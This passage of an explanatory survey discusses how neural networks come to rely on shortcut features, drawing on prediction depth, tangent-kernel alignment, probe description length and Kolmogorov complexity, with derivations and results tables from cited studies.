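| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, one class with a white patch (1.1) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.78% |

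In the first five pairs, the networks relied on the feature with the lower depth. The last pair had the smallest gap in depth, and accuracy on that pair varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Murali and colleagues explain that the random starting weights affect which feature the network uses when the two are about equally difficult.

This is good evidence that depth can forecast reliance, because they measured depth on each feature separately and reliance on the pair. But photographs of vehicles are harder to classify than handwritten digits on almost any measure, so the experiment does little to show that depth predicts reliance better than other measures do. And since both features in each pair were perfectly predictive, it cannot show how large a difference in depth would outweigh a given difference in predictivity.

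Murali and colleagues also used prediction depth as a warning sign in networks trained on real data. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs ranked a patient with the condition above a healthy one 94% of the time if the patient had a drain, and 74% of the time if not. The average prediction depth was 53 in a version of the data where every patient with the condition had a drain, and 75 in a version where none did. Clusters of examples with low prediction depth appeared after one epoch, and heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks.

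Even when the depth is low, later layers can contribute to the network's reliance on the shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) compared training on clean data with training on data that contained a shortcut, and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. The effect was spread throughout the network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the shortcut and deeper layers mostly losing core features.

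### Deriving learning speed from the tangent kernel

All these measures require training. The tangent kernel offers a way to calculate learning speed from the network's gradients. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and y(x) the correct label, +1 or −1. Let w be the list of all the weights, and L the loss. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, we can treat training as a continuous process with learning rate η:

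dw/dt = −η ∇L

Let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers that describe how much the output for x changes when each weight changes slightly. The output then changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dw/dt. For a squared-error loss, L = ½ Σ (f(x′) − y(x′))², where the sum runs over the training examples x′, this gives

df(x)/dt = η Σ K(x, x′) (y(x′) − f(x′)), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The tangent kernel K is large and positive for two inputs if the same changes in the weights raise the output for both, so correcting an error on one input also shifts the output for the other.

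Now collect the errors y − f for all the training examples in a list e, and the values of K in a square table. The equation becomes

de/dt = −ηKe

An eigenvector v of K is a pattern across the training examples that K only rescales, so that Kv = λv. The number λ is its eigenvalue. Let eᵥ be the amount of the pattern v in the current errors. It changes independently of the other patterns:

deᵥ/dt = −ηλeᵥ, so eᵥ(t) = eᵥ(0) exp(−ηλt)

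The error along each eigenvector shrinks exponentially, and it shrinks faster when the eigenvalue is larger.

Consider a small example with two training inputs, where K is 3 between each input and itself and 2 between the two inputs. One eigenvector gives both inputs the same label and has eigenvalue 3 + 2 = 5. The other gives them opposite labels and has eigenvalue 3 − 2 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error after 10 units of time is exp(−5), or 0.7%, of its initial size if the labels are the same, and exp(−1), or 37%, if they are opposite. The error falls to 1% after 9.2 units of time in the first case and 46 in the second, so the network takes five times as long to learn to separate these similar inputs as to learn to treat them alike.

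The derivation assumes that K stays constant during training, which is exactly true only for an infinitely wide network. In ordinary networks, K changes as the weights change.

### The alignment formula

A feature's labels rarely match one eigenvector exactly. Lim and colleagues therefore use a weighted average, which they call availability. Let g be the list of labels, +1 or −1, that a feature assigns to the training examples. The kernel alignment of g is

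A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

The numerator multiplies K(x, x′) by the two labels g(x) and g(x′) and adds up the results for all pairs of examples. It is large when the feature gives the same label to inputs that the kernel treats as similar. The term ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared labels, which here equals the number of examples. The term ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of K, and dividing by it makes the result independent of the kernel's overall scale. In terms of eigenvectors of length 1,

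A(K, g) = Σ (λᵢ/‖K‖) cos²θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between g and the i-th eigenvector. Labels that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues have a high alignment.

In the example with two inputs, ‖K‖ is √26, or about 5.1. Equal labels have an alignment of 10/(2 × 5.1) = 0.98, and opposite labels have an alignment of 2/(2 × 5.1) = 0.20. The first is again five times the second.

If a network starts with all outputs at zero and trains on g alone, its loss initially falls at the rate η gᵀKg. Alignment is therefore proportional to the initial speed of learning, but it does not determine how long learning takes to finish. Suppose that one feature lies entirely along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5, while another is split equally between eigenvectors with eigenvalues 9.9 and 0.1. The two features have the same alignment, but when the first feature's squared error has fallen to 0.005% of its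 original value, the second's is still at 41%.

### Results on birds, faces and digits

Lim and colleagues compared the alignment of the true labels with that of "shortcut labels" in several image datasets. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize blond hair and most of the blond people are women. For both, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and computed the kernel from 500 random training images at a time.

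They also trained a smaller network to separate 0–4 from 5–9 in two sets of handwritten digits. In one set, the shortcut was the colour of the digit. In the other, Patched-MNIST, it was a small patch in the corner, present on 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones. The table shows how much higher the alignment was for the shortcut labels than for the true labels after 1,000 training steps, averaged over five runs. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers, while the derivation above uses squared error.

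| Dataset | Cross-entropy loss | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Coloured digits | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |
| Patched-MNIST | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |

The shortcut labels had the higher average alignment in every case, but the Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than it appears. Lim and colleagues gave each of the four combinations of bird and background the label that the trained network chose for it most often, rather than using the background itself as the shortcut label. Only waterbirds on water counted as waterbirds. This label differs from the true one only for waterbirds on land, and a sample of 500 training images contains about six of those. The comparison therefore depends on very few images, and on a label that was itself based on the network's decisions. The final network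 agreed with the shortcut label on about 83% of test images and with the true label on about 82%.

With the digits, the shortcut labels came directly from the colour or the patch, so this circularity does not arise. Alignment matched the network's behaviour early in training but not at the end. The network's decisions agreed better with the shortcut at first, then with the digit. After training on coloured digits, it reached about 92% accuracy on test images where colour was uninformative, compared with more than 98% after training on ordinary digits. The shortcut did some lasting damage, but the digit had more influence in the end despite its lower alignment. Since the shortcut was wrong for 5% of the training images, this fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's finding that a core feature can overtake an imperfect shortcut.

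In another experiment with Patched-MNIST, Lim and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 pixel to 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. The alignment of the shortcut label rose with patch size. Size changes how strongly the patch appears in the input without changing how often it agrees with the label, so alignment responds to something other than predictivity.

The best evidence that alignment can track reliance comes from comparing networks with different starting weights. The networks were trained to distinguish dogs from cats in data where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, so color was a shortcut. When a ResNet-18 started from random weights, the shortcut label had the higher alignment, and the trained network relied more on color. When it was first pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many dogs and cats, the true label had the higher alignment, and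 the network relied more on the animal. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so a measure based only on the input or the rule could not have predicted this reversal.

### Correlation, competing shortcuts and large clusters

Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut's alignment rises as the shortcut becomes more correlated with the true label, so alignment fails the requirement that availability be independent of predictivity. One reason is that a core feature correlated with the shortcut also helps the network predict the shortcut. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers, a shortcut and a core feature, each +1 or −1, and that K(x, x′) is the dot product x · x′, as in a linear network. Both features have an alignment of 0.71 if they agree on half of the inputs and 0.95 if they agree on 95%. Computing the kernel before training, on inputs where the two features vary independently,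 would remove this effect.

That remedy does not work for a kernel measured during training, because the network's weights have already adapted to the correlated data. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020), from which Lim and colleagues take their formula, tracks the kernel during training on a two-dimensional toy problem. Over 2,000 steps, the twentieth-largest eigenvalue fell from 1.5% of the largest to 0.2%, as the kernel concentrated on a few patterns correlated with the classes. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) shows that such changes speed up learning and predicts that they are stronger in deeper networks. High alignment after 1,000 steps may therefore be partly due to the network having already learned the feature, so the circularity problem returns.

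Alignment can also fail to identify a shortcut that the network learns after a stronger one. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on a version of Waterbirds with birds 40% smaller, and this time included a label based on the background alone. The background label's alignment was consistently lower than the true label's, yet the network's final decisions were closer to the background label. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images. The true label had higher alignment because it is closer to this constant answer than the background label is. Subtracting the average from the labels and the kernel would remove the constant pattern, but not other shortcuts that the network learns first.

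A further limit comes from their theory of linear networks, in which the training inputs form round clusters. Suppose that the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions. Let π be the share of examples in one cluster, m the distance of its centre from zero, and S the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue for the direction of that cluster, and the size of the weight that the fully trained network gives to it, are

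eigenvalue = S + πm²

weight = πm / (S + πm²)

A larger cluster raises both. If S is close to zero, as Hermann and colleagues assumed in their kernel analysis of shortcut bias, the weight is 1/m and does not depend on the cluster's size.

The distance m has a different effect. Lim and colleagues conclude that a more distant centre raises the eigenvalue but lowers the weight, so the network may learn a feature quickly but give it little weight in the final decision. The formula supports this only when πm² is greater than S. When πm² is less than S, the weight also rises with m. With π = 0.5 and S = 1, moving the centre from a distance of 1 to a distance of 4 raises the eigenvalue from 1.5 to 9 and lowers the weight from 0.33 to 0.22.

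A smaller weight can also have a larger effect on the output, because the network multiplies the weight by the input's position along that direction. For an input at the centre of the cluster, the contribution is 0.33 × 1 = 0.33 in the first case and 0.22 × 4 ≈ 0.89 in the second. The eigenvalue therefore ranks the two cases correctly for typical members of the cluster, but incorrectly for inputs at the same position along the direction in both cases.

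## Description length of a probe

Researchers can measure how hard a feature is to learn by counting the labelled examples a probe needs, as well as the training steps. A probe may reach 97% accuracy on two features but need a hundred examples for one and a hundred thousand for the other. Description length combines the final probe's quality and the effort of reaching it into a single number, measured in bits.

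### Equal accuracy, unequal effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reused Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word in the vocabulary is assigned a random part of speech. They trained probes with two hidden layers on ELMo's word vectors, which form its lowest layer and ignore context. Accuracy was 93.7% for the real parts of speech and 96.3% for the random ones, so by this measure the random labels were slightly more available.

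The description length was 173 kilobits for the real part-of-speech labels and 302 kilobits for the random ones. The random labels have a longer description because the probe has to memorize them word by word, which takes more examples and a more complicated rule than learning the regularities that real parts of speech follow.

### The online code

A feature's description length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the feature's labels to a receiver who already has the inputs, or the network's activations for them. If both have the same probe, and the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with 0.93 takes about 0.1 bits, and one with 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. The total over all the labels is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits.

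The receiver does not start with a trained probe, however, so the description has to include the cost of conveying one. The online code, also called the prequential code, does this without sending any weights:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its starting weights and its training procedure, including the random seeds. They divide the n examples into S blocks, which end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n.
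2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label if the feature has K possible values.
3. Both train the probe on these labels and obtain identical weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block with this probe's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with an identical copy.
5. Both train the probe again on all the labels sent so far, and repeat the last step until no labels remain.

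The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs over the examples in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. In practice, the researcher computes the code length without transmitting anything, by training ten probes and adding up their losses, each on labels that the probe has not yet seen. Memorizing old labels therefore shortens the code only if it helps predict new ones.

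Suppose two features each have 1,000 binary labels, and the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode. After training on those 100, the probe for feature A already predicts well, while the probe for feature B improves slowly.

| Labels | Feature A (bits) | Feature B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–500 | 300 × 0.1 = 30 | 300 × 0.6 = 180 |
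| 501–1,000 | 500 × 0.1 = 50 | 500 × 0.1 = 50 |
| Total | 190 | 420 |

Both probes end at a loss of 0.1 bits per label, so comparing the final probes would show no difference, but the description of B is more than twice as long.

The uniform code would take 1,000 bits, so the online code compresses A by a factor of 5.3 and B by a factor of 2.4. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of networks that search for documents, defines extractability as this factor. The factor accounts for labels with many possible values taking more bits to begin with, but not for unbalanced labels. If a feature is present in 1% of examples, a probe that ignores the input and always predicts a probability of 1% needs only 0.08 bits per label, so researchers should compare features that are equally common.

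Voita and Titov also split the length into two parts. Encoding all 1,000 labels with the final probe would take 100 bits for either feature. They attribute the remaining 90 bits for A and 320 for B to learning the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support this interpretation with a proof in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They show that, for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected remainder is at least as large as the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, under a code suited to the training procedure. On two standard sets of small photographs, the remainder correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between the network's training and test performance.

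The remainder can be a large overestimate of how much the network has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares this online estimate with one from a newer code, in which a teacher network guides the learner throughout training, and finds that the online estimate is typically several times larger. The excess can affect a comparison of two features only if it is larger for one than for the other.

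### The variational code

The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, so this code treats each weight as a range of plausible values. Let α be the distribution of weights that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and β the distribution after training. The length is

L = KL(β‖α) − E Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to narrow α down to β. A weight that can take almost any value without harming the predictions adds almost nothing to it. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β. Training minimizes the sum, so the probe keeps only the precision and the units that save more bits on the labels than they add to the first term.

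Voita and Titov obtained similar lengths from the two codes. In this table, the first number in each pair is for real parts of speech and the second is for random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

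The variational probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On the word vectors, training reduced these to 33 and 49 units for the real labels, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on the word vectors ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while description length always ranked them correctly.

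The online and variational codes can disagree when the lengths are close. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code for the second layer was shorter with the trained network (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter with the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

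### Predicting how much evidence a network needs

Voita and Titov compared layers and tasks, but did not test whether a network relies on the features with short descriptions. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. In their data, the label is 1 exactly when the core feature is present. At first, every training example contains either both the core feature and a shortcut or neither, so both features predict the label perfectly. The researchers then replace a share q of the examples, up to half, with ones that contain only the shortcut and have the label 0, which lowers the shortcut's predictivity to 1 − q. The value of q at which a network stops following the shortcut therefore indicates how much predictivity the shortcut has to lose first.

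The shortcut's description length was measured with a classifier trained to distinguish examples with only the shortcut from examples with neither feature. For the core feature, the classifier was trained to distinguish examples with both features from examples with only the shortcut. In each case the other feature was constant and could not help the classifier, so the lengths do not depend on how well either feature predicts the label in the main task.

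The first experiment trained an LSTM on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2.

| Core feature | Length of core feature (kilobits) | Length of shortcut (kilobits) | Shortcut length ÷ core length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
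| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.0024 |
| Two adjacent numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.0015 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.0009 |

The ratio in the last column is the relative extractability of the core feature. A value above 1 means the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. But the network still made errors with a large share of such examples when the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal.

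The networks learned to recognize even difficult core features when the shortcut was also present, but not when those features appeared alone. The training data never contained the core feature without the shortcut, so the rule "both features are present" fitted the labels as well as the intended rule did.

The second experiment used language models and 20 datasets of artificial English sentences. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the core feature was whether a sentence followed a particular rule, such as subject-verb agreement. The other rules concerned words like "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation, and verbs whose object is missing because a word like "what" replaces it. Shortcuts included sentence length, tense and the presence of certain words. Each dataset started with 2,000 examples.

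For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest q at which the fine-tuned network's F-score, a standard combination of precision and recall, was above 0.99. They calculated the rank correlation between this q and each of several measures of extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that datasets with higher values of the measure always needed less evidence.

| Network | Core length alone | Shortcut length alone | Ratio | Difference |
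|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| LSTM on GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The ratio predicts reliance better than either length alone because reliance depends on how the two features compare. A core feature that takes 420 bits to describe is harder than a 190-bit shortcut but easier than a 900-bit one. The ratio also cancels anything that lengthens both descriptions by the same factor, such as long and complicated sentences. It more than doubles the correlation obtained from the shortcut's length alone for T5, but adds almost nothing for RoBERTa. The difference between the lengths works about as well as the ratio, so these results do not show which is better.

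The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 datasets. By the usual approximation, GPT-2's correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value between about −0.8 and −0.1. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the datasets share grammars and types of shortcut, and q could take only seven values.

Other reasonable choices of measure change the strength of the relationship. When the researchers replaced description length with the area under the validation loss curve, the ratio's correlation weakened to −0.64 for BERT, strengthened to −0.81 for T5 and vanished for the LSTM. In a summary of the study, Lovering and colleagues compare the ratio with the average F-score instead of q, and find correlations of 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for the LSTM. Extractability remains a useful predictor for the four pretrained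 models, but their ranking by strength of correlation depends on the outcome measure.

### What Lovering and colleagues measured

Lovering and colleagues used the online code from Voita and Titov, but they trained all the network's weights to detect the feature for each block instead of freezing them. Their description lengths therefore measure how quickly the whole network learns a feature as it sees more examples, which is close to the time a network needs to learn the feature in isolation. This probably helps the lengths predict reliance, because the network undergoes the same kind of training in the main task. However, the results do not establish that the description length of a probe on frozen activations would predict reliance equally well.

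In the LSTM experiment, the online code for two features was longer than the 200 kilobits that the uniform code needs for 200,000 binary labels. It took 242 kilobits for one feature and 398 for the other. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks. A network that has memorized a few hundred examples can assign high probability to the wrong labels for the next ones, and each such error adds far more than 1 bit to the code.

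These lengths therefore partly measure overconfidence, which depends on training settings as well as on the feature. If the sender could switch to the uniform code whenever the network did worse than chance, neither description would exceed 200 kilobits by more than a few bits, and the gap between the two features might nearly disappear. However, the order of the four features stayed the same when the researchers instead measured each core feature by distinguishing examples that contained it alone from examples with neither feature. The lengths were then 0.34, 194, 249 and 607 kilobits.

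Like Mehri and Schütze's study, this study is correlational, and Lovering and colleagues do not claim that extractability causes reliance. To test whether it does, they suggest training a language model on another task to make a feature more extractable, then fine-tuning it on the main task to see whether the model needs less evidence.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score for each response instead of a correct label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test in this setting. GPT-2 had to continue the opening of a film review. A separate model rewarded it for positive text if the core feature was present in the prompt, and for negative text if it was not. The researchers created most of the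 features by adding characters or words to the start of the prompt.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Core length | Shortcut length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 |
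| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | 5.64 |

When the training prompts contained no evidence against the shortcut, the average reward on prompts with only one of the two features rose with the ratio. At higher ratios, the model also needed less evidence to earn a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut. It needed none for the most extractable core features, but for "film" it needed evidence in 1% of the training prompts, for the rating in 5% and for the number of spaces in 50%.

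The last of these figures does not show that GPT-2 had learned to count spaces, because the correct response to a prompt with only the shortcut is negative text, and a model that always writes negative text gets a high reward on such prompts. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward collapse on prompts with both features, and suggest that the model had adopted this policy.

The study is small, with six feature pairs for film reviews and four for a second task about toxic text. The researchers discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. For a larger version of GPT-2, they used the description lengths measured on the smaller one. The results agree in direction with those of Lovering and colleagues, but cannot show whether the relationship is equally strong.

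Cruz and colleagues also trained a small Transformer on Lovering and colleagues' four number features, with a vocabulary of 10 digits instead of 50,000 numbers. The features ranked in the same order, but the lowest ratio was 0.29 instead of 0.0009. The ratio for a pair of features therefore applies only to the network and dataset used to measure it.

### Dependence on the probe

Voita and Titov found that description length was stable across probe settings, but all ten probes had at least one hidden layer. A linear probe can give a very different result. It cannot compute the XOR of two random bits from the bits themselves, so its description of that feature is at least as long as the uniform code, no matter how much data there is. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the rule and then encode the remaining labels in almost no additional bits.

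Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue against fixing the probe in advance. They consider linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, each with a range of penalties on large weights, and keep whichever has the highest Bayesian evidence. The evidence is the probability that a type of probe gives to all the labels, averaged over the weights that are plausible before training. It is closely related to the online code, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the ones before it:

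−log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The right-hand side is the online code for blocks of one label and a probe that updates its weights by Bayes' rule.

Immer and colleagues found that the best probe for properties of single words and for grammatical links between words usually had a hidden layer, except on random activations. Linear probes were best for two tasks about whole sentences, where they may have learned little more than the most common answer. They could also overfit when the penalty on their weights was too small. A linear probe is therefore not necessarily the fairest way to measure how easy a feature is to extract.

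Their aim was to compare representations, and the best probe for forecasting reliance may be different. If a developer plans to freeze a network and train only a linear layer on top, a linear probe matches that training, and a feature that needs a hidden layer to decode is unavailable. If the developer plans to train the whole network, Lovering and colleagues' approach of using the network itself as the probe is the closer match.

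Researchers still use frozen activations when they want to study the representation itself. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies an online code to Chronos, a network for time series. The method updates one probe continuously on a mix of old and new examples, which takes less compute than retraining for every block. It also requires that the probe fail to compress a control task.

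### Dependence on the amount of data

Description length also depends on the number of labels. If the probes in the earlier example continued at 0.1 bits per label for another 9,000 labels, the description length would be 1,090 bits for feature A and 1,320 for feature B. The ratio of A to B would rise from 0.45 to 0.83, although the features had not changed. The order can also reverse. If B's probe instead improved to 0.05 bits per label after the first 1,000 labels while A's stayed at 0.1, B would have the shorter description after another 4,600 labels.

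Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, observed such a reversal in ELMo. The description of the part-of-speech labels was 12% shorter with the word vectors than with the first layer when there were 461 labelled examples, but 76% longer when there were 474,838. A probe learns quickly from the word vectors at first, but they lack the context it needs for high accuracy.

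Their remedy is to choose a target loss ε and count only the bits above it. If L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples, the surplus description length is

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

With ε = 0.1, feature A has a surplus of 90 bits and feature B a surplus of 320, and further labels at 0.1 bits each add nothing to either surplus. If the probe never reaches the target with the available data, the result is only a lower bound, and there is too little data to draw a conclusion. Whitney and colleagues also propose counting the examples needed to reach ε. Both measures still depend on the type of probe and how it is trained, and the choice of ε can determine which feature scores better.

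Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss that the network actually achieves. They apply the online code to the fine-tuning of a whole language model, to find out whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the model already had or teaches it a new one:

EDL = L − n × (final loss on test data)

Researchers can compute the excess description length without choosing a target, but it is hard to use as a measure of availability. Donoway and colleagues show that its expected value is zero for random labels, because the model learns nothing that helps with new examples. It is also zero for a feature that the model predicts perfectly from the start, so only the final loss distinguishes a feature that needs no learning from one that the model cannot learn.

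Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the dependence on data into a prediction. They propose that a network trained on N examples uses the feature for which the total

C + N × H

is smallest, where C is the cost in bits of describing a model that uses the feature, and H is the average number of bits per label that the model leaves unexplained. In theory, C is the length of the shortest program for the model, which nobody can compute in general, so they estimate it with the online code. A shortcut with a low C wins when data are scarce, and a more predictive core feature takes over when N exceeds

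(C of core − C of shortcut) / (H of shortcut − H of core)

Suppose that the shortcut has a description length of 90 bits and the core feature 320, and that the core feature determines the label. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.9 leaves 0.47 bits per label unexplained, so the switch to the core feature should come at 230/0.47, or about 490 examples. With a predictivity of 0.99, it leaves 0.08 bits, and the switch should come at about 2,850. This formula shows how a difference in availability trades off against a difference in predictivity, which a probe's accuracy or a ratio of lengths does not.

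Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that also had a colour and a faint pattern of pixels at the edge. As the data grew, trained networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can make a network less reliable. The pixel patterns were highly predictive but took many bits to memorize, so a network should ignore them when data are scarce and use them when data are plentiful. The formula assumes that gradient descent finds the shortest total description, and one artificial image dataset is limited support for such a general claim.

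## Complexity of the rule that computes the feature

Marty and colleagues' formula relies on the length of a shortest program, which they could estimate only by training networks. A measure of the rule's own complexity would need no training and could not depend on how often the feature agrees with the label. It would also define "simple" in the common claim that networks prefer simple features. The most general definition of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity.

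### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If U is the computer that runs the programs, then

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

For a feature, x can be the list of its values on every possible input. A binary feature computed from seven input bits has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so x is 128 bits long. A short program can print x if the feature equals the first input bit, but if the 128 values are random, no program that prints x is likely to be much shorter than x.

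A trained network only has to match a feature closely, so *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition from earlier work in which a feature's complexity is that of the simplest function that predicts the feature with error below a small threshold δ.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But this second program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not exceed a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but researchers usually cannot rule out a shorter program.

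The value also depends on the computer, known as the reference machine. If an interpreter for machine B takes c bits on machine A, then A can run every program written for B, and

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The same holds in the other direction with a different constant. Neither constant depends on x, so for a string of millions of bits the choice of machine hardly matters.

For short rules, the choice of machine can decide which feature ranks as simpler. Suppose two features have complexities of 30 and 50 bits on one machine, and translating between this machine and another takes 200 bits each way. Under the invariance theorem, either feature could then be the simpler one on the second machine. For a binary feature of seven-bit inputs, a program can always store the list of 128 values. The complexities of such features therefore span only about 128 bits, which is much less than the length of an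 interpreter for an ordinary programming language.

### Compressing a feature's outputs

In practice, researchers replace K with something they can compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on a method for compressing files. They list the feature's values in the numerical order of the inputs, then split the list into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not already occurred. For a list of n values with N words when read forwards and N′ when read backwards,

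K_LZ = log₂(n) × (N + N′)/2

Lists of only zeros or only ones get the value log₂(n). For a feature equal to the first of seven bits, the list is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. It splits into three words (a zero, then 63 zeros and a one, then the remaining ones), so K_LZ is 7 × 3 = 21. A random list of the same length has about 21 words and a K_LZ of about 150.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used this measure to find out which functions a network computes before any training. Their network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew up to ten billion random settings of its weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, almost none would appear twice. Instead, some appeared very often, and all of these had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This agrees with a general bound on the probability P(f) that random weights compute the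 function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable estimate of K, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound implies that a complex function must be rare, but it allows a simple function to be rare too.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias affects what a network learns. They used a ten-layer network in which a larger spread of the random starting weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with a small spread of weights made far fewer errors than the one with a spread eight times as large, but both did badly on very complex targets.

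They explain that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the bias toward simple functions is slightly weaker, the network will usually compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. With the larger spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the much greater number of complex functions.

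These experiments are good evidence that complexity affects learning, but they don't include competing features. They measure how well a network recovers one rule from half of its values. They also show that the same rule can be easier or harder for the same architecture to learn depending on the scale of the starting weights, which no property of the rule alone can explain.

### Counting the pieces of a decision boundary

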